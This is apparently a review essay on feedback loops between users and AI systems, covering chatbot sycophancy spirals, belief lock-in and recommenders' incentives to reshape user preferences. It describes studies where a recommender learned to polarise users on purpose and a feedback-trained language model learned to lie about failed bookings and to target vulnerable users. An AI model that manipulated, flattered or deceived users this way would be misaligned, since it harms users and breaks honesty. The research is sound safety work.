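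### Sycophancy that grows with satisfaction

The models so far hold the gain constant, but Paul Gallacher's *When sycophancy becomes endogenous* (2026) lets it vary. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), his model extends Chandra and colleagues' model of a conversation by making the chatbot's sycophancy respond to the user's satisfaction. Spirals then develop faster, and sycophancy can arise even if nobody built it in.

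The echo-trap equation can illustrate why this matters, though the rule below is not Gallacher's. Suppose that satisfaction rises with conviction, and the gain rises with it as a₀ + c·H². If c exceeds r/3, a false state can exist while even odds are still stable. With r = 0.5, a₀ = 0.9 and c = 0.3, a user who starts at 60% drifts back to 50%. One who starts at 75% is past the tipping point of 71% and ends at 97%. Testing the chatbot on undecided users would not reveal this danger, because their gain is below 1.

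Whether user satisfaction increases sycophancy is uncertain. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. If developers followed such ratings, the gain would stop rising near its present level. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 suggests the opposite, although those ratings reward single replies and are weak evidence of whether a user wants more of the same.

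### A friend who knows better

*Teacher Knows It Best* (July 2026) places the user in a social network. Her neighbours pull her towards their own beliefs, and a few well-connected "teachers" learn the truth and ignore everyone else's opinion. The paper uses one equation for the average user, in which the influence of ordinary neighbours cancels out because they are as misled as she is. The teachers add the term w(H_A − H), where w is their total weight and H_A is their belief.

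This term lowers the loop gain from a to a − w and supplies evidence of strength −w·H_A. If the user with no lean, r = 0.5 and a gain of 2 has one knowledgeable friend with a weight of 0.5, her gain falls to 1.5, and removing the false state takes evidence of 0.33 instead of 0.90. The friend provides that much once the friend is about 66% confident of the truth. If the friend's weight is 1 or more, there can't be two stable states, whatever the friend believes, and the user's belief changes gradually with the friend's instead of tipping.

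Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula for the time at which the false state disappears. Such a time exists largely because they assume that the teachers' log odds move towards the truth at constant speed forever, and so eventually outweigh any chatbot.

Their main simulations over time also do not show lock-in in the strict sense, which requires two stable states. With r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.4, two stable states are possible only if the gain a exceeds 2√(0.8 × 0.4), or about 1.13, and the simulations use a = 1. Without teachers, the average user's belief in the falsehood ends near 77%, mainly because the chosen rates make her lean that way from the start.

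### Lock-in through mutual trust

A loop can also lock in a belief without flattery, if people count the same evidence again when it comes back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models N agents, one chatbot and N − 1 people, who estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a noisy measurement and combines all her measurements so far with the chatbot's latest estimate. The chatbot forms that estimate from what people report to it.

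The chatbot and the people each weight an estimate by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. The chatbot multiplies the precision of each person's report by λ₁, and each person multiplies the precision of the chatbot's report by λ₂. A value of 0 means ignoring the report, 1 means trusting it as much as one's own belief, and above 1 means trusting it more. People treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already includes their own earlier reports.

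Each round of this double counting multiplies the stored precision by

ρ = √((N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂),

while the precision of a person's own measurements grows only in proportion to time. If ρ is above 1, early evidence soon outweighs anything new. Everyone's confidence then grows exponentially while their estimates stop improving. Qiu and colleagues' theorem states that beliefs reach the truth with probability 1 if (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. (As printed, it refers to people's private averages, which approach the truth in any case. The proof concerns their combined beliefs.)

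With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to lock in a belief, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. For a single user, the condition is λ₁·λ₂ > 1. Full trust on both sides (λ₁ = λ₂ = 1) reaches this threshold but doesn't exceed it, so a belief locks in only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself.

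"Probability 0" also doesn't measure the size of the error. Above the threshold, each round's measurements have less weight in the final belief than the previous round's, by roughly a factor of ρ. With 100 people and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.11, ρ is 1.1, and the group's final belief is about as accurate as an average of 21 rounds of measurements. If only the people take measurements, that is 2,100 measurements, and the typical error is about 2% of a single measurement's. For a single user with the same ρ, it is about 22%. The group's belief is therefore only slightly wrong, but the group is far too sure of it. The danger is greater when the first measurements share a bias or the true value changes later, because the group can no longer correct itself.

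Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible and extend the result to trust that varies slowly, as long as the sum of the products of mutual trust stays above a constant greater than 1. But if trust falls below the threshold, the inflated precision decays. In a simplified version with a single ρ, if ρ is 1.1 for 100 rounds and then drops to 0.9, the old inflated evidence no longer outweighs the rest after about 65 more rounds.

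They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that consulted a common authority on four contested topics. Opinions converged near one end of the scale in every case, probably in part because the agents were instructed to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex.

### An assistant that holds the user to her past

Not every account of lock-in has a threshold. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider an assistant that keeps a running average M of the user's values V and pulls her back towards it. Leaving out friends and random changes, their rules are

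M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t)),

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)),

where E stands for the values that suit her current circumstances, w for how fast she learns from them, α for the assistant's influence and λ for how fast it updates its picture of her.

If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the rules imply that she eventually trails them by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, she trails four times as far behind as she would without the assistant. The lag shrinks smoothly as the assistant learns faster, with no tipping point. Strict lock-in occurs only if the assistant never updates, and the lag then keeps growing.

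Tomašev and colleagues also describe a *trust trap*. In their model, a user relies more on the assistant when it represents her accurately, so she keeps relying on it even when neither of them has kept up with changes in the world. The assistant therefore keeps her too close to her starting point, unlike in the echo-trap model, where she moves away from it.

### Which numbers come from data?

None of the values in the echo-trap model comes from data. Those for r₁, r₂, the gains, the evidence and the noise were chosen for illustration, as were the network model's values. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only ratios such as a/r affect where a belief settles. A gain of 2 therefore can't be compared with a chatbot's measured rate of agreement. Qiu and colleagues also assume their trust values, and their simulation represents trust only by a phrase in the prompt, such as "high trust".

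The closest measurement to the echo gain comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which found that 36.3% of the chatbots' messages included a summary of the user's own statements. This shows that echoing is common in harmful conversations, but the model requires a measure of how much the push grows as the user becomes more convinced. The flattery gain has no comparable measurement.

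Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives evidence about the sign of the total gain. In the equation, a positive gain on its own always leaves two users with opposite leanings further apart than they would be without a chatbot. In the experiment, chatting brought participants closer together, apparently because the information in the replies outweighed the echo. For longer exchanges, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence in both directions between user and chatbot from the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking.

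## Does the system gain by changing the user?

In the models so far, the user's state shifts as a by-product when a recommender shows what got the most clicks or a chatbot agrees with her. But a system that maximises reactions over time may also gain by changing her, because a changed user may react more.

Suppose a recommender makes two recommendations in a row. If it starts with item A, it gets a reaction worth 1 and leaves the user's taste unchanged, so the second recommendation also gets 1. If it starts with item B, it gets 0.8, but B changes her taste so that the second recommendation gets 1.5. A *myopic* system, which maximises only the next reaction, picks A. A *long-horizon* system, which maximises the sum, picks B, because 2.3 is more than 2. If the system multiplies the second reaction by a discount factor γ, it picks B when 0.8 + 1.5γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > 0.4.

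The total of 2.3 adds the user's reaction under her original taste to her later reaction under her changed taste. If her original taste values the later content at 0.5, B was worth only 1.3 to her by that taste. The system then gained 0.3 by choosing B, while she lost 0.7. The system can't see this loss in its click data, which record only the 1.5 that her changed taste gives the later content.

We can test whether the reward caused the drift by asking what the system would choose if B did not change the user's taste. Later content would then earn at most 1, B would total 1.8, and the long-horizon system would pick A. So it picks B only because B changes her taste. Now suppose A also shifts her taste a little, as repeated exposure does in many of the earlier models. A myopic system still picks A, and the user drifts even though the change did not affect the system's choice.

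### How selection can undo myopia

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that making a system myopic does not always remove its incentive to change users. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, but also by causing such a shift, either by making its users more predictable or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the system behaves as if it weren't there. Myopic training usually hides the incentive to change users, but a different training method can reveal it.

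They test this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, since defecting always earns 0.5 more at the present step. Cooperating therefore corresponds to item B, which lowers reward now and raises it later.

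Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. Each one still maximised only its next reward, but the selection process could favour those that benefited from their own earlier moves. Results were similar in a second test, where learners predicted two random numbers with a mean of zero, and a deliberately bad guess for one made the other perfectly predictable at the next step.

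Even without selection, a learner that gives the future no weight can fail. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it tends to earn 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. Cooperation therefore has the higher average reward, even though the benefit comes from the previous move. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured cooperation.

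Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who liked their recommendations returned more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the most accurate replaced the least accurate. Accuracy rose faster than in runs without this selection, and users' interests changed faster and by more.

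Higher accuracy alone speeds up drift, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, so it is better to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. At equal accuracy, selection led to more drift when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders can exploit the incentive.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets any later benefit from its actions. This largely restored myopic behaviour in the game but did not reduce drift in the news simulation. In that simulation the user populations grow apart, so what works for one may not work for the next.

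A company that trains a recommender on immediate clicks adds a long-horizon selection step if it compares several versions for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. The simulations don't show how much extra drift this would cause on a real platform.

### A recommender that polarises first

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the sum of its rewards, so it has a long horizon by design. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the system's incentives with a causal diagram. A recommendation affects the user's hidden preferences, these affect her later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. *User tampering* is learnable if the system can increase its reward by changing the user's preferences. A trained system exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations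 did not affect preferences.

This is the same test as for item B. It detects influence but not whether the influence is harmful. A music service that starts a newcomer on easy pieces so that she will enjoy harder ones later would also count as tampering.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on centrist or right-wing articles with probability 0.1. Each right-wing article she is shown multiplies her click probability for left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. They base this assumption on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. If the factor averages 1.2, for example, showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one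 loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately but adds 0.08 expected clicks to each later left-wing recommendation. The recommender gains clicks overall if at least four left-wing articles follow.

A Q-learning recommender learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user what she liked, since nothing could polarise her in this model. The same pattern appeared with users whose preferences were not in the training data.

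A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third and then stayed with the source that had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning consistently learned to manipulate users when a safer policy did about as well. But the simpler recommender also polarises users. Its ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.2, three such articles raise the strongly left-wing user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.69.

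The comparison therefore doesn't show what a system would lose by leaving opinions alone. In this model, the system can gain many clicks by polarising the strongly left-wing user. If her preferences never changed, 30 articles would earn at most 12 clicks on average, compared with 22.5 at the ceiling of 0.75 clicks per article.

### Giving no credit for changed preferences

Instead of shortening the horizon, a designer can stop rewarding gains that come from changed preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for any *delicate* part of the world, meaning one for which it is hard to specify a good outcome and easy to do harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example. Their *path-specific objective* scores an action a by

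E[reward if the system does a, but preferences develop as under a default action].

With the user's original taste as the default, item B scores 1.3 and item A scores 2. Even a long-horizon system then picks A.

In a small example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. A path-specific agent that treats the person's position as the delicate part takes the long route and gets 1. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short route, so it adapts to the change but has no incentive to cause it.

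Farquhar and colleagues then applied the objective to the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the delicate part. They tried three defaults: interests stay the same, interests develop under a random recommender, or each user's interest in their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

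To use the objective, the designer must estimate how a user's preferences would have developed under the default, and what she would then have clicked. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish this, so the designer needs a simulated user or further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a model of her preferences can go out of date. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that relies on her old profile will keep showing her little political content. The designer can avoid this by taking her present taste as the default at each decision, but then any drift the system has already caused becomes part of the default.

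### Drift without an incentive

In the news simulation, the path-specific objective, which removes the system's incentive to change users' interests, slowed the drift in those interests but did not stop it. Even a random recommender changed users' interests, because users in this model become more interested in whatever they see. A myopic system can therefore change them too.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not chosen to change it rarely do harm. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but can survive being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions.

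Most of the earlier models assume that the system gains by changing the user. In Rossi and colleagues' example, most of the extra clicks come from the change in the reader's opinion, although the recommender never chooses articles to cause that change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of incentive that includes many such by-products. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. If the item with the highest immediate reward happens to change her taste, the system has an incentive to influence her by this definition, but by Farquhar and colleagues' definition it has one only if the change itself can affect the reward. The broader definition is better for predicting whether her preferences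 will drift, though the narrower one is more useful when predicting whether a change in the objective will help.

A short horizon can also encourage harmful influence that a long one would prevent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a clickbait headline earns more than real news today but makes the reader lose trust in later recommendations. A system with a short horizon shows the clickbait because it ignores the later loss, while one with a longer horizon avoids it until the last step. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

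They also prove a result in the other direction for a system that adds up a user's reactions. If the system can permanently change her preferences, and its average reward per step is then higher than the best it could get without changing them, influencing her is always optimal over a long enough horizon. In the two-item example, this would apply if the later content kept earning 1.5 per step instead of 1. No single horizon therefore removes the incentive to influence the user in every case.

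### Whose preferences should count?

In the two-item example, whether B is better than A depends on which of the user's tastes should judge it. Carroll and colleagues turn this into a formal choice. The usual model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. They add a set of *cognitive states* θ, which include preferences, beliefs and moods. Each has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ. Three natural objectives over H steps are

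- initial preferences: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- current preferences: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- final preferences: Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the state of the outside world and a the action. By her initial preferences, item A is better, at 2 against 1.3. By her current preferences, B is better, at 2.3 against 2. Her final preferences also rate the first item in hindsight. If the changed user would value B at 1.5, it scores 3.

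The table shows what a system would do under each of seven objectives in three of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Bob rates conspiracy content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. Derek wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one, a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The last column is the clickbait example with a horizon of at most two steps.

| Objective | Show Bob conspiracies? | Push Derek into poetry? | Show clickbait? |
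|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Only if he starts as a believer | Yes | Yes |
| Current preferences | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| Final preferences | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
| Next reaction only | Only if he is already a believer | Yes | Yes, until she loses trust |
| Preferences as they would develop without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current preferences, with influence forbidden | No | No | No |
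| Must be acceptable to every possible self | No | No | No |

Judging by current preferences allows the system to convert Bob. The first item scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Judging by final preferences ignores Bob's original objection completely, so converting him gives a positive total even with a horizon of one step.

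Optimising for Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a believer and later changes his mind, the system tries to convert him back. Updating its record of his preferences may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same.

A system that evaluates outcomes by the user's initial preferences may still change his taste. It best serves Derek's original ambition by making him a poet, but this turns him into someone who rates that life at −10 per step. The same happens if the system uses the preferences he would have developed without it, which is how Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal of Farquhar and colleagues. The system gets no credit for changing Derek's taste, but the change is a side effect of giving him what he wanted.

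The last two objectives avoid all these outcomes but are very cautious. Under the last one, a policy is acceptable only if every self the user could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This permits influence when all of those selves agree, but in examples like Bob's it permits only inaction. That could be a serious limitation for a tutor or therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

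An eighth objective relies on one set of preferences that the designer considers correct. It works if the designer chooses the right set, but the original problem was how to choose that set.

A defender of current preferences could reply that the system is right to convert Bob if he really enjoys conspiracy content at +100 a time. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare the scores of his earlier and later selves on one scale. The total of 2.3 for item B relies on the same assumption. The judgement that B harmed the user instead assumes that her original taste is the right standard.

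The mathematics can't determine which assumption is right. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user, who later feels energised. The example has the same structure as Bob's, but many people who object to Bob's conversion would approve of this change.

Even if designers agreed to serve current preferences, a system would still have to recognise them. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on simulated histories covering months of conversation, in which life events changed the user's preferences. The histories mentioned each event but never stated the new preference, and the models failed to infer it. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than chance errors would predict. An assistant meant to serve a user's current preferences may therefore act on her earlier ones by mistake.

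### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot training often relies on people's ratings of finished replies. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final-preferences objective, because raters judge a reply after it has influenced them. Training can then favour flattery, a confident tone or the omission of inconvenient facts.

In an early experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The model showed almost no harmful behaviour at first, but such behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

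One of Williams and colleagues' four settings closely resembles the two-item example. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who tried it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

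In the other settings, the model could get better ratings without changing the user's preferences. It agreed with extreme political views, encouraged drug use in users who already wanted encouragement, and told customers that a failed booking had succeeded. These results show that training on ratings can reward harmful replies, but they aren't evidence that it rewards changing the user's preferences.

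When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave such encouragement only to them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A model trained on everyone's ratings can therefore learn to respond differently to a recognisable minority, and a dynamical model of the loop for an average user would not capture this difference.

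Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only a little. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

These results all came from training with horizons of one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and did not cause significantly more harm, so the experiment doesn't show what a capable long-horizon system would learn.

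More recent evidence also concerns short horizons. The thumbs-up ratings that probably made GPT-4o more agreeable in April 2025 did not reward it for changing users over time. Models can also become more deferential when they are not trained for approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on plain questions and by 11 points when the user stated a belief.

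Some researchers therefore want training to account for effects over longer periods. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that current training rewards replies that feel supportive in the moment, even when they lead to worse outcomes later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes collecting preference data over longer periods and training on measured long-term effects, such as loss of skills.

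Carroll and colleagues' proof about long horizons suggests that a penalty for lost skills would work differently from a longer-term signal. The penalty would count a harm that the user may not notice at the time, much as a longer horizon reveals the harm done by clickbait. But if the longer-term signal is the user's later approval, the system can also gain by changing what she approves of.

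## What if the user tires, resists or steers the system?

In most of the models so far, the user always responds to what she sees or clicks according to the same rule. Whether the loop runs away, settles or reverses depends heavily on that rule. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, therefore derive update rules from three effects that psychologists have studied in experiments, and simulate them all with the same recommenders.

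### Three psychological effects as update rules

In these rules, the user's taste is a vector π, each item is a vector v, and her rating r of an item is πᵀv plus noise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast her taste changes.

*Mere exposure* means that people come to like what they see often. Her taste moves a fixed fraction of the way to the item:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(v(t) − π(t)).

*Operant conditioning* means that people return to what turned out better than expected. It depends on a surprise s, which compares the latest rating with an average of earlier ones that gives recent ratings more weight:

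π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·|s|·(sgn(s)·v(t) − π(t)), with s = arctan(r(t) − average of earlier ratings).

A pleasant surprise moves her towards the item and an unpleasant one towards its opposite. (The paper prints the difference in s the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.)

*Hedonic adaptation* means that people drift back to their usual level of satisfaction. Her taste returns to a constant baseline π̄, whatever the system shows:

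π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(π̄ − π(t)).

Mere exposure reinforces the loop and hedonic adaptation dampens it. Operant conditioning does each in turn.

In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew a mere-exposure user's taste to one item, where it stayed. Mere exposure, unlike biased assimilation, can also make her like an item she initially disliked. When the recommender chose by softmax instead, her taste kept moving across the range of items.

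With operant conditioning, the same greedy recommender made the user's preferences swing. A good first item is a pleasant surprise, so her taste moves towards it, she rates it higher, and the system shows it again. Her expectations then catch up with her ratings. Once the two nearly match, a little noise can push her rating below what she expects. Further disappointments follow until she has almost no preference left. Eventually her expectations drop far enough for something else to please her, and the cycle restarts. Someone who watched only the rising half of the cycle could mistake it for lock-in. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings and did not test their rules on data from a real recommender.

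Hedonic adaptation alone returns the user to her baseline. Combined with mere exposure to a single item, it leads to the fixed point

(γ₁·v + γ₂·π̄)/(γ₁ + γ₂),

where γ₁ is the strength of exposure and γ₂ that of adaptation. This has the same form as the end points in Rossi and colleagues' model, with the baseline taste in place of the initial opinion. The simulations use γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.01, so a user who sees one item forever ends up 91% of the way from her baseline to that item. Adaptation as strong as exposure would stop her halfway.

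Curmei and colleagues criticise Jiang and colleagues' model because it allows unbounded interest in one kind of content, which they find implausible. No mixture of their own three rules can make the taste vector grow without limit, but that is because the rules are built from averages, so boundedness is as much an assumption as a finding. They also call it unrealistic for a model to predict that users consume a single type of content almost all the time, yet mere exposure with a greedy recommender predicts this.

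In their last experiment, a recommender showed only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved, which made that taste circle faster. It beat softmax on two things a platform might measure, average rating and variety of consumption, but it did so by deliberately changing what the user liked.

### Boredom as negative feedback

In the experiments behind these rules, liking sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In one that Curmei and colleagues review, each further exposure to a product's proportions raised their attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between 10 and 60 seconds in. Curmei and colleagues classify the second result as hedonic adaptation, but in their rule for that effect, the change does not depend on what the user has just heard. Enjoyment that falls because of exposure and recovers with rest is boredom,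 or satiation, and needs a separate rule.

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, provide one. Each item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and follows

s(t+1) = γ·(s(t) + u(t)),

where u is 1 if the system has just shown the item and 0 otherwise, and γ is the share of satiation that remains after one step. The user's enjoyment of the item is b − λ·s, where b is her enjoyment when it is fresh and λ measures how much satiation spoils it.

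In this example, items A and B both have b = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5. The table compares showing A every time with alternating between the two.

| Step | A every time | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 (A) |
| 2 | 8 | 10 (B) |
| 3 | 7 | 9 (A) |
| 4 | 6.5 | 9 (B) |
| 5 | 6.25 | 8.75 (A) |
| 6 | 6.13 | 8.75 (B) |
| Total | 43.9 | 55.5 |

In the long run, repeating an item yields 6 per step, and alternating between items yields about 8.7. Liu and colleagues prove that cycling through the items is optimal if the items are identical and satiation has no noise. In that case, the system can pick whatever the user would enjoy most at the moment, because this produces the cycle.

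If the items differ, that greedy choice can give a lower total. Suppose B is worth 13.5 when fresh and the system has four steps. The greedy system shows B three times and then A, for a total of 45.5. Showing A third and B last raises the total to 47. Planning over a longer horizon benefits the user here, because the system gains by letting her recover from B and her underlying taste never changes.

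Slow boredom can look like lock-in for a long time. With the same two items, but with satiation that builds up and fades slowly (γ = 0.98 and λ = 0.1), the greedy system shows B 63 times in a row before A becomes more attractive. From then on, about one item in seven is A. A researcher who fitted a model without boredom to the first 60 steps would find a system stuck on one item. To tell boredom from lock-in, the researcher could withhold B for a while. A bored user's enjoyment of B would recover, with half of the satiation gone after about 34 steps.

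Boredom doesn't always widen a narrow selection. With these numbers, it can lower B's value by at most 4.9, so if B were better than A by more than that, the greedy system would show B forever.

### A user whose past choices count

Boredom fades, but a user's history may also have lasting effects. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) study a system that offers a menu of k out of n items in each round. The user picks one with probability proportional to its score, which depends on the share of her past choices that went to each item. A score can rise or fall with familiarity, or depend on several items at once. The system doesn't know in advance how the scores depend on her history.

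Their algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. This guarantee holds only under three conditions.

- Every item keeps a score of at least k²/n, on a scale up to 1, whatever the user chose before. With menus of 5 from 100 items, this minimum is 0.25, so she can never find one item more than four times as attractive as another. With 10,000 items the ratio can reach 400.
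- The system can work out her preferences for any history from experiments close to an even mix of choices.
- The benchmark includes only sufficiently varied mixes of items that the system could bring about from any history.

The second requirement exists because an average over a long history changes slowly. After 1,000 choices, raising an item's share from zero to one half takes another 1,000 choices of that item alone, and then lowering it to one quarter takes 2,000 choices of other items. A system that had to produce many histories with very different item shares could need exponentially many rounds.

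The third requirement excludes "rabbit holes", in which early choices change later preferences drastically. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm, even one that knows the user's preferences exactly, can keep shrinking its average loss relative to the best fixed way of choosing menus. This is because some rewards are available only to a system that commits early to a course no later menu can reverse. The result makes variety a condition for learning reliably, but it doesn't show that variety yields more reward than a rabbit hole.

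Forgetting relaxes some of these conditions. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) models a user whose old choices gradually lose weight. If her memory is long but still short compared with the whole interaction, and each item's score grows roughly in proportion to its share of that memory, the system can compete with almost any mix of items, even when the minimum score is arbitrarily small. A user who forgets is less bound by her past choices, but the system can also steer her more easily. If her memory spans only a fixed number of rounds and her scores don't follow this roughly proportional pattern, efficient learning can be impossible even with constant rewards.

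### A user who clicks less when she drifts

None of these users tries to influence the outcome. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) introduces a user who knows that content changes her opinions and limits how much of it she consumes. Their extended model, in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), makes her clicks random and adds friends. It resembles Rossi and colleagues' model, except that content affects her only if she clicks on it. Otherwise, only her initial opinion and her friends influence her.

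In the model Mollabagher and Naghizadeh analyze, the user starts with some probability of clicking. Whenever her opinion is at least a tolerance δ from where it began, she divides that probability by a number κ greater than 1. They prove that if clicking every time would move her opinion by more than δ, her clicking probability falls to zero with probability 1. If no friends influence her, her opinion then returns to its starting point.

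One of their simulations puts a weight of 0.4 on the user's initial opinion, 0.1 on her friends' opinions and 0.5 on the content. She starts at −1, and the content is always at +1. Suppose first that she has no friends and that the 0.1 applies to her own present opinion. One click moves her from −1 to 0, and one skip then takes her back to −0.8. With δ = 0.35, κ = 1.2 and an initial clicking probability of 0.9, every click triggers one cut. She clicks about 25 times in 500 recommendations, compared with 450 for a user who never adjusts. The opinion of the user who never adjusts settles near 0 on average, a drift of about 1.

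A reactive user who has friends can still drift. If her friends all start at −1 and click on everything, they settle near 0.11 and pull her to about −0.78. She then drifts by 0.22, compared with 1.02 if she had kept clicking nine times in ten. In this model, resistance permanently reduces her drift but does not remove the influence that reaches her through other people.

The user gives up nearly all of the content, partly because the rule can lower her clicking probability but never raise it again after her opinion has recovered. A user without friends who clicked on a constant 29% of items would drift by 0.35 on average, exactly the tolerance. If each click is worth 1 and she has no friends, the reactive policy is better for her in the long run if content has less than about 53% of the weight in her utility and keeping her opinion has the rest.

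### Users who train the recommender

A user can also try to change what the system shows her. In a survey for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023), nearly 60% of respondents said they actively curated their TikTok feeds. One pressed "like" on animal and comedy videos they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker content. Others hid real interests so that the app would not fill their feeds with related videos.

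Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, observed such behaviour directly. They gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. People told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as people told that it mainly used listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not.

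Haupt and colleagues model the consequences as a game in which users' tastes are fixed. After a short trial phase, the system shows each user one type of content. Suppose a minority user likes 90% of niche items, 90% of mainstream items and nothing made for the majority. The trial contains one item on average, and the system classifies users as if they all behave honestly. If she picks a mainstream item but no niche one during the trial, the system classifies her as a majority user and then shows her only content she dislikes. She has a 19% risk of this if she behaves honestly, but can avoid it by skipping all mainstream items in the trial.

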